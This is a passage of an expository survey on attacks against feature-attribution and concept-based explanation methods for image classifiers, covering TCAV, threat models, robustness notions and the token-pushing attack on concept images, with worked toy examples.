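# How concept-based and feature-attribution explanations can be attacked

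## What explanation methods compute and which data they need

An explanation method takes a trained machine-learning model and some data and reports what the model's outputs depend on. Two widely used kinds are feature attribution and concept-based explanation. A feature attribution gives each input feature, such as a pixel or a table column, a number for its contribution to one prediction. A concept-based explanation is about something a person would name, such as stripes or the colour red, and people usually define that concept by collecting examples.

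Developers use explanations to find faults that accuracy figures don't show. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026), a doctoral thesis on attacks against feature attributions, describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a horse photographer's watermark. The European Union's data protection regulation and its AI Act also call for explanations of automated decisions. These uses all depend on the explanation reflecting what the model does. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), a survey of more than 50 papers, treats an explanation as a function of two arguments, the model and the data. Someone who controls either argument can change the explanation, often without changing any prediction. The possible attacks on a method therefore depend on what it computes from the model and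 which data it uses.

### Activations and gradients

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers that a hidden layer produces for an input x are its activations for x. Here f(x) denotes the activations at a chosen layer, and hₖ denotes the remaining layers, which turn those activations into a score for class k. The network's score for class k is then hₖ(f(x)). If a layer produced only two numbers, its activations for a picture would be a point in the plane. Real layers produce thousands, so the activations are a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

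A gradient is a list of slopes. Suppose that raising the first activation by 0.01 raises the zebra score by 0.03, while raising the second by 0.01 lowers the score by 0.01. The gradient of the zebra score at that point is (3, −1). The slope in any other direction is the dot product of the gradient and that direction, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. For example, the slope along (1, 1) is 3 − 1 = 2. A score has a gradient with respect to the activations of a layer, as here, and another with respect to the pixels of the input. Both hold only for very small changes around the point where they are computed.

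### Feature attributions

The simplest attribution method is the plain gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. The common version for images takes absolute values, keeps the largest of the three colour channels for each pixel and rescales the result to between 0 and 1. The method needs the model's weights and the input being explained. In deep networks, the resulting pictures are noisy and scattered. Another weakness is that the gradient measures how the score responds to a tiny change in the input, which Noppel notes is not strictly the same as relevance.

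A hypothetical model with one feature shows the difference. Its output equals the feature's value up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger values. At an input of 2, the slope is zero, so the plain gradient gives the feature no credit, even though setting the feature to 0 would lower the output to 0.

Integrated gradients deals with this by adding up slopes along a path. The user picks a baseline x′, often a black image, and the method follows the straight line from x′ to the explained input x. The attribution of feature i is

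(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average slope of the score in feature i along the line.

In the one-feature model with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole output. With a baseline of 1, the slope is 0 along the whole line, so the attribution is 0, even though the model, the explained input and the prediction are the same.

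Grad-CAM works at a late convolutional layer, where the activations form a stack of small maps that keep the layout of the picture. It weights each map by the gradient of the class score, averaged over the map's positions. It then adds up the weighted maps and enlarges the sum to the size of the picture. The result depends on the chosen class. Noppel uses a photograph of a dog and a cat in which Grad-CAM highlights the dog for the class "labrador" and the cat for "tabby cat". The method needs a network that begins with convolutional layers, the network's activations and gradients, one input and a choice of class.

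LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no gradients. It cuts the picture into patches and makes copies, about 2,000 by default, in which some patches are grey. It gets the model's class probability for each copy and fits a simple linear formula that predicts this probability from which patches are present. The weights in the formula are the explanation. LIME therefore needs one input, the model's outputs for the altered copies, and a rule for removing a patch. The removal rule matters because pictures with grey patches look unlike anything in the training data, and Noppel considers the model's outputs for such pictures unreliable.

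SHAP, another method in this group, uses the Shapley value from game theory. The Shapley value divides the proceeds of a joint effort by giving each player the average change in the proceeds when that player joins, over all orders in which the players could join. In SHAP, the features are the players and the model's output is the proceeds. A model for tables cannot run with a column missing, so SHAP has to fill in a value for each feature that has not yet joined. It commonly takes this value from reference data, a background sample of other inputs. The attributions then add up to the difference between the model's output for the explained input and its average output over the reference data, so every SHAP explanation is a comparison with that sample.

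### Concept activation vectors and TCAV

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, raised two objections to attribution maps. Each map covers one picture, so a user who wants to know about a whole class has to look through many of them, and the user can't choose what a map highlights. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), gives one number for a whole class and a concept the user chooses. The standard example is testing whether stripes matter to a network's zebra score.

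The user first collects positive examples, which show the concept, and negative examples, which do not. For stripes, the positive examples could be photographs of striped objects, and the negative examples are usually random images. The sets can be small. For the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept from a search engine and found that the concept "arms" mattered most, which fits an earlier observation that a network's representation of a dumbbell included the arm holding it. The concept does not have to be a label the network was trained on, and the user does not have to modify the network.

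The user then runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier finds a flat boundary between the two sets of activations. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) names logistic regression as the prominent choice in the official TCAV code. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing toward the positive examples. A quicker alternative skips the classifier and subtracts the mean of the negative activations from the mean of the positive ones. Two variants, PatternCAV and FastCAV, use this idea. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) discusses how closely they are related.

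The linear classifier's accuracy measures how well its boundary separates the clouds. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether the network encodes a concept, for which this accuracy is evidence, from whether the network uses the concept for its prediction. For example, a layer can have a direction that clearly represents stripes but has no bearing on the class being predicted.

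The second question calls for gradients. For each input x of the class, TCAV takes the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations and forms its dot product with the CAV v:

S(x) = ∇hₖ(f(x)) · v

In TCAV, S(x) is the slope of the class score for input x in the direction of the concept. For example, if the class is "zebra" and the concept is "striped", a positive S(x) means that a small step towards "more striped" raises the zebra score for that picture. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which S(x) is positive, so a score near 1 means that a small step towards the concept raises the class score for almost all of them.

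The last step is a significance test, which is needed because any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with fresh random negative examples, typically 500 times, and apply a two-sided t-test to the scores. If they can reject the hypothesis that the mean score is 0.5, they count the concept as related to the class. In their experiments, this filtered out a spurious high score for dots in the zebra class.

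The test measures whether repeated runs agree with one another, so with hundreds of consistent runs, a mean score only slightly above 0.5 can pass. The more important weakness for an attack is that the runs change the negative examples but keep the same positive ones. Any problem with the positive examples is therefore present in every run, and the test cannot distinguish it from a real effect.

A variant called relative TCAV replaces the random negatives with examples of rival concepts, so the choice of negatives determines what the concept is contrasted with. To compare stripes with dots and a mesh pattern, for example, the user trains the classifier to separate striped images from images of the other two patterns. The resulting direction is specific to that comparison.

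### A toy example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Take a layer with two activations. The positive examples have their mean at (3, 1) and the negative examples at (1, 1). The mean-difference CAV is

(3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0),

so in this layer "more of the concept" means a larger first activation. Take five images of the class, and let the gradients of the class score have the first coordinates below. Their second coordinates can be anything, because the CAV has a zero in that place. They would start to count as soon as the CAV tilted.

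| Class image | First coordinate of gradient | S(x) with CAV (2, 0) | S(x) above 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | yes |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | yes |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | yes |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | yes |
| 5 | −0.2 | −0.4 | no |

Four of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8.

Many experiments summarize the same column differently. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2021) uses the magnitude score in its attacks on TCAV. This score is the mean of S(x) over the inputs that the model assigns to the class, which in the toy example is 4.8 / 5 = 0.96. Unlike the share, the magnitude score has no fixed range and depends on the length of the CAV. If the CAV were scaled to unit length, (1, 0), as is the convention of Kim and colleagues, the magnitude score would be 0.48 and the share would still be 0.8.

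The two scores can respond very differently to the same change. If the gradient of image 5 changes from −0.2 to −5, the share stays at 0.8, because the image already counted as a "no", but the magnitude score drops from 0.96 to −0.96. If instead only the gradient of image 4 changes, from 0.3 to −0.05, the share falls to 0.6 and the magnitude score only to 0.82. A claim that an attack "changed the TCAV score" therefore means little unless it specifies which score the experimenters measured.

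The share is also unstable for a concept with little real influence, because S(x) is then close to zero. Schnoor and colleagues show that small fluctuations in the CAV then flip the sign of S(x), which changes whether an input counts toward the share. With N examples, the variance of the CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but the share can stay as erratic as before. Their remedy is a smooth function that counts an input as about half when its S(x) is near zero. They derive the function's properties under a Gaussian model of the noise and don't consider an adversary, but a small deliberate change can also flip the sign wherever sampling noise can.

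### How well TCAV works without an attacker

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV without an attack, in a setting where they could estimate the right answer. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of the data that differed in how often the caption was wrong. A network that relied on the caption should do badly on pictures without one, so accuracy on such pictures showed what each network had learned to use. For the cab class, all four networks relied more on the image than on the caption. For the cucumber class, this varied between networks. The TCAV scores followed this pattern closely.

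Fifty crowdworkers also viewed attribution maps from these networks and judged how important the image and the caption had been to the model. They ranked the two correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. This is good evidence that attribution maps are hard to read. The comparison with TCAV is somewhat uneven, since people had to interpret the maps while TCAV gave its numbers directly. The whole test used only three classes and untampered data.

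### Basic vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a model go wrong. In the classic case, the change flips a classifier's label but is too slight for a person to notice. Kim and colleagues tested their own method, TCAV, on two such inputs, a noise image and an unrelated photograph, both altered until a network labelled them as zebras with near certainty. Their TCAV scores for stripes were distributed differently from those of real zebras, and the researchers suggested that such a mismatch could help detect attacks, though perhaps not fully defend against them. This approach assumes that nobody has altered the stripe images.

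Adversaries usually make such changes with projected gradient descent. The adversary chooses a quantity to raise or lower, computes its gradient with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that helps, and then brings any pixel that has changed too much back within a fixed limit. Repeating these steps produces an image that has the effect the adversary wants and still looks normal. Brown and Kvinge use 20 steps and a limit of 8/255, so no colour value changes by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The quantity can be a class score or the distance between the current explanation and one that the adversary prefers.

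Data poisoning means tampering with a dataset to make the results computed from it wrong. Usually the adversary tampers with training data to produce a faulty model. Baniecki and Biecek also apply the term to cases where the model is unchanged and the adversary alters or selects the data the explanation method runs on.

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model behave abnormally only when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Adversaries commonly plant backdoors by poisoning the training data. Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because the trigger may not appear in any test image.

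With white-box access, the adversary knows the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients in it. With black-box access, the adversary lacks this knowledge and can at best send inputs and read the outputs. An adversary without the weights can still prepare an attack on a surrogate model, which stands in for the victim's, and hope that the attack also works on the victim's model. A threat model covers the adversary's goals and constraints as well as its access.

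The terms "white-box" and "black-box" also describe explanation methods themselves. Grad-CAM is a white-box method because it reads activations and gradients, while LIME is a black-box method. This classification is independent of what the adversary knows about the model. An adversary with full knowledge of the weights can attack LIME, and one who has never seen them can attack Grad-CAM through a surrogate model.

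### The inputs of each method

Brown and Kvinge describe a concept-based method as a function that maps a model, positive examples, negative examples and an explained input to an explanation. For TCAV, the explained input is a set of class images. Faceted feature visualization draws a picture that excites a neuron and steers the picture towards a concept, so its explained input is the neuron. Feature attributions fit the same scheme with fewer or different data. An adversary might be able to change anything listed in the table.

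| Method | What it uses of the model | Explained input | Other data and choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | gradients | one input | class |
| Integrated gradients | gradients | one input | class, baseline |
| Grad-CAM | activations and gradients at a convolutional layer | one input | class, layer |
| LIME | outputs only | one input | class, way of cutting up the input, filler for removed patches |
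| SHAP | outputs only, in its model-agnostic form | one input | class, reference data |
| TCAV | activations and gradients at one layer | a set of class inputs | class, layer, positive examples, negative examples |

The table omits training data because none of these methods needs to read them, although users often take negative examples or reference data from the training set. Training data affect the explanation through the model, so an adversary who poisons them attacks the entry in the second column.

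## How a threat model for explanations differs from one for a classifier

In the usual threat model for a classifier, the adversary controls only the input and tries to change the model's label for it. Anyone who knows the correct label can check the result. An explanation method draws on more data than a classifier, and there is rarely a correct explanation to check against, so the adversary's goals, access and limits need their own definitions. Brown and Kvinge define them for concept-based methods, and Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) define them for feature attributions in *SoK*.

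### Goals and access for concept-based methods

In symbols, the four-input scheme from the previous section is

explanation = E(m, P, N, x)

where m is the model, P the positive examples, N the negative examples and x the explained input. Brown and Kvinge add a function F that takes two explanations and returns a number for how much they differ. TCAV produces a single score, so F can be the difference between two scores. Faceted feature visualization produces a picture, so F has to measure how different two pictures look.

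The adversary adds a small change to each positive example, which turns P into an altered set P*. Brown and Kvinge distinguish two goals:

- In an untargeted attack, the adversary makes F(E(m, P, N, x), E(m, P*, N, x)) as large as possible. The explanation should end up far from what it would have been without the attack.
- In a targeted attack, the adversary picks another concept with its own positive examples Pₜ and negative examples Nₜ, and makes F(E(m, Pₜ, Nₜ, x), E(m, P*, N, x)) as small as possible. The explanation for the attacked concept should look like the true explanation for the other concept.

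In both cases, the attacker may change each colour value in an image by no more than a fixed limit, so that the user does not notice the attack.

Their example is a classifier for stop signs, which are red in North America. An untargeted attack on the images that define "red" could make the colour appear unimportant, so that people lose trust in the model. A targeted attack could alter the images that define "blue sky" until the sky appears to matter as much as red. This would also cast doubt on the model, because the weather should have no bearing on whether something is a stop sign. Both attacks discredit a model that works, but the same formulas also cover an adversary who wants to protect a bad one. If a classifier did rely on the sky, an attack on the "blue sky" images could hide that reliance.

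The untargeted goal does not specify whether a score should rise or fall. Suppose that "red" has a magnitude score of 0.9 before the attack. A rise to 1.7 and a fall to 0.1 are equally successful under F because both change the score by 0.8, although only the fall makes red look unimportant. An adversary who wants the explanation to give a particular impression of the model has to add a direction to the formula or choose a target.

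Brown and Kvinge assume that the adversary can read and change the positive examples, before or after the user collects them, and has access to the victim's model or at least a surrogate. The adversary does not need to change the model, the negative examples or the class images. But calculating F exactly would require knowing the negative examples, the class images and the explanation method, because the formulas contain them. Brown and Kvinge's attack, token pushing, instead optimises a simpler quantity inside the model, so the adversary does not have to know which explanation method the victim will use.

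### Goals and limits for feature attributions

Noppel and Wressnegger consider methods that explain individual predictions of an existing model. They describe an attack as an optimisation problem in which the adversary uses what they know to find the change that best achieves their goal within certain constraints. They sort attacks by what the adversary can change.

With input manipulation, the adversary changes the input whose prediction the user wants explained. The change may have to be too small to notice or confined to one region, as a sticker is. Sometimes a single change must work on many inputs. With model manipulation, the adversary changes the weights or supplies a different model. With system manipulation, the adversary controls everything between the input and the outputs, so the prediction and its explanation can come from different models.

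In this 2024 scheme, poisoning the training data is an indirect way of manipulating the model. Noppel's later thesis makes dataset manipulation, meaning manipulation of the training data, a separate category, which changes the numbering. M2 means model manipulation in the 2024 paper but dataset manipulation in the thesis, where model and system manipulation become M3 and M4. Neither version has a category for positive examples, which are not the input being explained and which the model may never see in training.

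Attacks on explanations differ in what they do to the prediction and to the explanation. In a prediction-preserving attack, a photograph of a dog keeps the label "dog" while the attribution map's highlight moves from the animal to the background. In an explanation-preserving attack, the label changes but the map stays the same, so it doesn't reveal the attack. A dual attack changes both. For example, an attribution map would normally highlight a sticker that makes a model misclassify a picture, but the adversary can design the sticker so that the label changes and the map gives the sticker little weight. Noppel's thesis adds explanation-only attacks, in which the adversary does not care what happens to the prediction.

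Noppel and Wressnegger also use the terms "untargeted" and "targeted", but they reserve "targeted" for attacks that aim at one fixed explanation, whatever the input. If the desired explanation depends on the input, they call the attack semi-targeted. One example inverts each attribution map, so that important regions look unimportant and vice versa. By this definition, Brown and Kvinge's targeted attack is closer to semi-targeted, because it aims to give "blue sky" the score that "red" gets for whichever class is being explained, such as stop signs or fire engines.

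An adversary who manipulates a model usually needs it to pass some test of its predictions. Noppel and Wressnegger define two versions of this constraint. A manipulated model is ε-accurate if its test accuracy is at most ε below that of an honestly trained model. Two models are ε-agreeing if they give different labels to at most a fraction ε of inputs.

Suppose the original model misclassifies 10 of 100 test inputs and the manipulated model misclassifies 10 others. Both are 90% accurate, so the manipulated model passes any accuracy test that the original passes. Yet the models disagree on 20 inputs, so on this test set they are ε-agreeing only if ε is at least 0.2. On the same inputs, agreement is always the stricter condition, because two models that disagree on a share ε of inputs cannot differ in accuracy by more than ε. Noppel considers accuracy the more reasonable constraint in most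 scenarios. Agreement matters when the adversary replaces a model already in use, since people may notice if familiar cases get different predictions.

### Where an adversary can act

The following table combines the two threat models and adds the reference data that methods such as SHAP need. It describes typical cases.

| What the adversary changes | Likely adversary | Access needed | What must stay unchanged | Explanations affected |
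|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained input | someone who submits or intercepts inputs | that input, plus the model, a surrogate or the ability to query the model | appearance of the input, and its label if the attack is prediction-preserving | one, or many if the same change works on many inputs |
| Positive examples | someone who supplies or stores the concept images | reading and changing the images, plus the model or a surrogate | appearance of the images | all that use this set |
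| Negative examples | someone who supplies the contrast images | choosing or changing the images | their apparent suitability as a contrast | all that use this set |
| Reference data | someone who draws the background sample | choosing or changing the sample | its resemblance to the full data | all that use this sample |
| Training data | someone who contributes data | changing data before training | test accuracy | from a few chosen inputs to all inputs of the model |
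| Model | someone who trains, hosts or passes on the model | changing or replacing the weights | accuracy or agreement | from inputs with a trigger to all inputs |
| Whole system | the operator | both outputs | accuracy or agreement | any that the system issues |

The rows are not ordered by strength. An operator who controls the whole system can overwrite any output but, as Noppel points out, cannot change training data that belongs to someone else. An adversary who poisons that data may have no access to the finished system.

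Brown and Kvinge tested only attacks on the positive examples. They argue that these attacks matter most for concept-based methods because people reuse the same positive images for many explanations, but they also call for work on the negative examples, the model and the explained input. Baniecki and Biecek classify Brown and Kvinge's attack as data poisoning, alongside attacks that bias the data sample used to compute a SHAP explanation.

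### Differences from attacks on classifiers

A deployed classifier takes one input and returns a label. Its developers may also have to protect the training data and the weights. A TCAV user has to protect all of these, plus the positive and negative example images of the concept. These images are easy to overlook because they play no part in deployment. A developer who has secured the model and its training data may still have downloaded the concept images from a public website.

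Developers commonly monitor a classifier by measuring its accuracy, but this does not reveal an attack that affects only explanations. When an adversary alters positive examples, every prediction stays the same because the model does not use those images to make predictions. Baniecki and Biecek's notation reflects this, since their definitions of attacks through altered inputs and altered models usually require predictions to stay similar, while their definition for altered explanation data does not. An adversary who retrains a model does have to preserve its accuracy, but if they succeed, an accuracy test will not detect the attack.

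A third difference is that explanations usually have no correct label to compare against. A classifier's test set contains the right label for each input, so errors are easy to count. Noppel notes that correct explanations exist in some settings, such as artificial datasets or images in which experts have marked the relevant parts. Even there, he advises an adversary who wants to go unnoticed to imitate the explanations of an honestly trained model. Such a model often relies on something other than what the experts marked, so an explanation that matched their annotations too well could look suspicious.

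For this reason, threat models measure an attack's success by comparing explanations with and without the attack. Brown and Kvinge's F is one such comparison. Because F measures change rather than error, an attack could score well on it even if the original explanation was poor. Computing F also requires both explanations, so a victim who has only the altered images cannot compute it.

The owner of a model is normally the defender in a classifier's threat model, but may be the adversary in one for explanations. A bank that has to explain its decisions to a regulator may prefer an explanation that hides unfair treatment, and it controls both the model and the explanation. Noppel and Wressnegger regard system manipulation as especially important for this reason. They also observe that the owner can easily satisfy the agreement constraint in full by keeping the original model for predictions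 and replacing only the explanations. Comparing old and new predictions would then reveal no difference.

### The person who reads the explanation

A misleading explanation does harm only if someone believes it or acts on it. Noppel deliberately leaves human perception out of his taxonomy, but Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) make it central in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*. They compare the model's label with the true label and the label a person would give, and the model's explanation with the person's own reasons. Their framework covers attacks that change the input and explanations of single predictions.

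In a standard attack on a classifier, the person is right and the model is wrong, so the attack may fail if the person sees the model's output and has time to intervene. Vadillo and colleagues describe another possibility, which they call human error confirmation. If a doctor misreads a scan that the model classifies correctly, an adversary can alter the scan to make the model repeat the doctor's mistake. This removes the disagreement that might have led the doctor to look again.

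Explanations give an adversary further opportunities. A wrong label is more convincing if the explanation supports it. A wrong explanation can do harm even when the label is right. For example, a bank may correctly reject a loan application but give the wrong reason, so the applicant tries to fix something that didn't affect the decision. An adversary might also make the explanation point to race or religion, so that a fair model appears discriminatory.

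The attacks an adversary can use depend on who checks the output. Someone with no expertise may accept any combination of label and explanation. Someone with moderate knowledge expects the explanation to fit visible features of the input or the predicted class. A patient, for example, may be unable to diagnose a skin lesion but can see whether the attribution map highlights the dark spot. An expert will notice a plain mistake, so the adversary has to rely on ambiguity. In a photograph with two objects, the adversary could make the model predict the less prominent one and make the map highlight it. If nobody has time to check the output, as in a self-driving car, the adversary has no reason to attack the explanation.

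These scenarios rest on argument, not experiments. Baniecki and Biecek do describe a study by Schneider and colleagues that tested people. Its 140 crowdworkers gave 3,500 answers about whether a model had judged the sentiment of a text correctly, some of them after seeing manipulated explanations. The manipulation deceived many of the crowdworkers. This supports the general concern, but crowdworkers judging film reviews differ greatly from doctors or auditors with professional training.

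The stop-sign example seems to conflict with the advice to keep explanations plausible. An engineer who is told that red does not matter to a stop-sign classifier will be surprised, and can blame either the model or the explanation. The attack works only if the engineer blames the model. Hiding a real reliance on the sky should be easier, because the engineer hopes to find that the sky is unimportant.

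### When a changed explanation is false

An explanation that changes after an attack may still be accurate, because the computation it describes may have changed too. Noppel and Wressnegger accept this for attacks that change the label. If a small alteration to a picture changes the model's label from "dog" to "cat", the explanation should also change, because it now explains why the model chose "cat".

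The same applies to some attacks that don't change the label. If an adversary moves the input to a point where the model's gradient is different, the new plain gradient is correct for the new input. The user's mistake is to treat it as a general account of what the model relies on in the picture.

Some developers retrain a model with an added objective term that rewards explanations for matching the regions experts consider relevant, hoping the model will learn to use the object and ignore the background. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that an adversary would use similar training to forge explanations. The model may have learned to use the object, or it may have learned only to produce explanations that highlight it, and the explanations alone can't show which.

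With perturbed positive examples, it is possible to say precisely where the mistake lies. In the toy example from the previous section, the CAV was (2, 0) and the TCAV score was 0.8. Now suppose that an adversary alters the positive images so that their mean moves from (3, 1) to (1, 3), while the negative mean stays at (1, 1). The new CAV is

(1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2)

Only the second coordinates of the gradients now affect S(x). If these are all −0.5, S(x) is −1 for every class image and the TCAV score falls to 0.

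Every step of this calculation is correct. The model represents the altered images around (1, 3), the CAV points from the negative examples towards them, and a small step in that direction lowers the class score. The reader's mistake is to believe that the altered images still stand for stripes in the model. They look striped to a person, and the report still uses the label "striped", but the CAV is based on images that the model no longer represents as striped.

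The attack does show that the model's representation of stripes breaks down after tiny changes to an image, which may be worth knowing. But the user asked how much stripes matter when the model classifies ordinary pictures of zebras, and the attack changed the answer to that question without changing the weights or the zebra pictures. The class score still responds to the first activation exactly as it did before.

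Conflicting explanations can reveal corruption even when the correct explanation is unknown. If the model, the class images and the intended concept are all unchanged, at least one of two conflicting explanations must be wrong. If the input being explained has been altered, whether the new explanation is wrong depends on what the user wants to know. The alteration changes the subject of a question about the exact pixel values, but not of a question about the scene in the picture. Retraining the model also changes the subject, so someone has to check separately which features the retrained model's predictions depend on. If an operator presents explanations of a second model as explanations of the first, the claim about their origin is false even if the explanations look reasonable.

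### Notions of robustness and why they conflict

Noppel and Wressnegger also define what it would mean for explanations to withstand an attack. Each of their definitions says that if two inputs meet a certain condition, their explanations must be alike in a certain way. The condition can be that the inputs are close together, that they have the same label, or both. There can also be no condition, in which case the requirement applies to every pair of inputs. There are three ways for the explanations to be alike:

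- They are identical, apart from their overall scale.
- They differ by no more than a fixed amount.
- They differ by no more than K times the distance between the inputs, for some fixed number K. Mathematicians call this Lipschitz continuity.

Combining four conditions with three kinds of likeness gives twelve notions of robustness, some stricter than others. A requirement for all nearby inputs is stricter than one for nearby inputs with the same label, because it covers more pairs. A Lipschitz limit is stricter than a suitable fixed limit. With a Lipschitz constant K of 2, explanations for inputs at most 0.1 apart can differ by at most 0.2, so they also meet a fixed limit of 0.2. But that fixed limit would allow a difference of 0.2 even between inputs 0.001 apart, where the Lipschitz limit would allow only 0.002.

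Noppel and Wressnegger dismiss three of the twelve notions as too strict to be useful. Explanations reveal almost nothing if they must be identical or similar for all inputs, or identical for all inputs with the same label. The remaining notions can still differ widely. Noppel and Wressnegger found that some researchers use "attributional robustness" for a Lipschitz limit, while others use it for a fixed limit on nearby inputs with the same label, so the same claim in two papers can mean very different protection.

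A robustness guarantee can also apply either around one input or across the whole input space. For a network built from piecewise linear units, one can calculate a region around an input where the gradient is constant. Plain-gradient explanations are identical throughout that region, which is a strong guarantee for that input. The guarantee does not cover other explanation methods, and the size of the region varies between inputs.

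The right notion of robustness depends on the adversary. Against a prediction-preserving attack, it is enough to require similar explanations for nearby inputs with the same label. This requirement does not cover a dual attack, which also changes the label. The defender can cover it by requiring similar explanations for all nearby inputs, whatever their labels. But this helps an explanation-preserving adversary, who wants to change the label while keeping the old explanation. To expose that adversary, the explanation would have to change noticeably whenever the label does, which would benefit an untargeted dual adversary, who wants both to change.

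Part of this conflict is a logical contradiction. When two nearby inputs have different labels, one rule requires their explanations to be similar and the other requires them to be clearly different. For continuous inputs such as idealised images, any model that uses more than one label has such pairs, because inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. No explanation method can then satisfy both rules everywhere. Both rules can hold around an input if every input within the chosen distance has the same label, so the rules clash in fewer places when a model's predictions are more robust.

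Noppel and Wressnegger wrote these definitions for pairs of inputs, but similar ones are possible for pairs of concept datasets. The original positive examples P and the altered set P* would count as close if no colour value differs by more than the limit. Brown and Kvinge's untargeted attack is then a search for a close set that gives a very different explanation. Changing the positive examples cannot change a prediction, so the condition about labels is unnecessary, and an explanation-preserving adversary gains nothing by changing them. A defender can therefore require stability here without the conflict described above. But a method that returns the same score for P and P* has to disregard a real difference between the model's activations for the two sets.

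## Perturbing the images that define a concept

The previous section assumed that an adversary could move the mean activation of the positive examples. In reality the adversary can only edit pixels, so they need to find small pixel changes that move the activations a long way. Token pushing, which Brown and Kvinge first posted online in October 2021, is a method for finding such changes.

### The token pushing algorithm

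The adversary starts with the positive examples and a copy of the victim's model, or a surrogate, and then takes four steps:

1. Choose a hidden layer. As before, f(x) denotes the activations of that layer for an image x.
2. Choose a destination for the activations. In an untargeted attack, the adversary collects images that have nothing to do with the concept, runs them through the network and averages their activations. The average is a point called the centroid, written μᵤ. In a targeted attack, the adversary does the same with positive examples of another concept and gets the centroid μₜ.
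3. Alter each positive example so that its activation comes as close as possible to the centroid, without changing any colour value by more than a limit ε, which Brown and Kvinge set to 8/255.
4. Replace the original images with the altered ones.

The third step is an optimisation problem for each image xᵢ. In the untargeted attack, the adversary looks for the change

δᵢ = argmin ‖f(xᵢ + δ) − μᵤ‖, over all δ with no entry larger than ε in size,

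and in the targeted attack for

δᵢ = argmin ‖f(xᵢ + δ) − μₜ‖, over the same δ.

Here "argmin" means the δ that minimizes the expression, and the double bars stand for the straight-line distance between two points. Brown and Kvinge solve both problems with projected gradient descent.

The victim then fits a CAV to the altered set as usual. The network maps the altered images nearer to the centroid, so the CAV points from the negative examples towards the altered images' new positions.

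The attack needs little computing power. With 40 images and 20 steps per image, the adversary computes 800 gradients. Brown and Kvinge ran their attacks and the explanation methods on two graphics cards, one of which came with a Google Colab Pro subscription.

### Why the adversary does not need to know the explanation method

The two formulas contain only the model, the positive examples and images that the adversary picks. These are enough for the attack because both methods that Brown and Kvinge attacked start by fitting a linear separator to the activations of the positive and negative examples. The positive examples affect the explanation only through that separator, so an error in the separator affects everything the method computes from it.

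For a CAV that is a difference of means, the effect has a simple formula. If the attack moves the mean positive activation by d, the CAV changes from v to v + d. The slope of the class score for each class image x then changes from S(x) to

S(x) + ∇hₖ(f(x)) · d.

A CAV from a trained classifier doesn't follow this formula exactly, but it responds to the same movement.

The formula also shows a weakness of the attack. The explanation changes only if d has a component along the gradient of the class score, and token pushing does not use this gradient. It may move the activations a long way in a direction that has no bearing on the class and hardly change the TCAV score. An adversary who knew the class and the explanation method could target the TCAV score directly and would probably do better with the same limit on pixel changes.

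Brown and Kvinge claim generality only for methods that use a linear separator. Some later methods draw a more complicated boundary around a concept. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* gives the example of concept activation regions, which use kernels to fit curved boundaries. A curved boundary might not protect the user, because the method would still fit it to the displaced activations.

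### The toy example under attack

In the toy example, the positive examples have their mean at (3, 1), the negative examples have theirs at (1, 1), and the CAV is (2, 0). Suppose that the adversary's centroid lies at (0, 1) and that the attack moves every positive activation by (−3, 0). The mean of the positive examples is now (0, 1), and the new CAV is

(0, 1) − (1, 1) = (−1, 0).

The gradients for the five class images are the same as before, since nobody has touched the model or those images.

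| Class image | First coordinate of gradient | S(x) with clean CAV (2, 0) | S(x) with attacked CAV (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| 5 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

Only image 5 now has a positive S(x), so the TCAV score falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The magnitude score falls from 0.96 to −0.48. A user would conclude that the concept counts against the class.

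The reversal happens because the centroid lies beyond the negative examples, as seen from the original positive ones. In an untargeted attack, the centroid may well be closer. The adversary's unrelated images and the victim's negative examples are often both random photographs, so their averages should be similar. If the centroid were at (1, 1), a perfect attack would give a CAV of (0, 0), which has no direction. A trained classifier would still return some direction, but it would depend on leftover differences between the two sets and on which random photographs the victim used. Such an attack removes the concept from the CAV but doesn't necessarily reverse the CAV's direction.

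### Results for TCAV

Brown and Kvinge ran most of their experiments on InceptionV1 (also known as GoogleNet), an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They took most concept images from the Describable Textures Dataset, which contains pictures of textures such as "striped" and "scaly". The adversary had white-box access.

The experiment on the untargeted attack used concepts that ought to matter for a class, such as stripes for zebras and scales for four kinds of snake. Each concept had 40 positive examples, and the centroid was computed from 1,000 random ImageNet images. TCAV was run 70 times, each time with a different set of 50 random images as negative examples, to compare the magnitude scores from the clean and the altered positive examples.

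They also added Gaussian noise, meaning random changes to the pixels, to the positive examples for comparison. If the noise lowers the score as much as the attack does, the adversary's optimisation adds nothing, and the drop comes from the explanation method's fragility.

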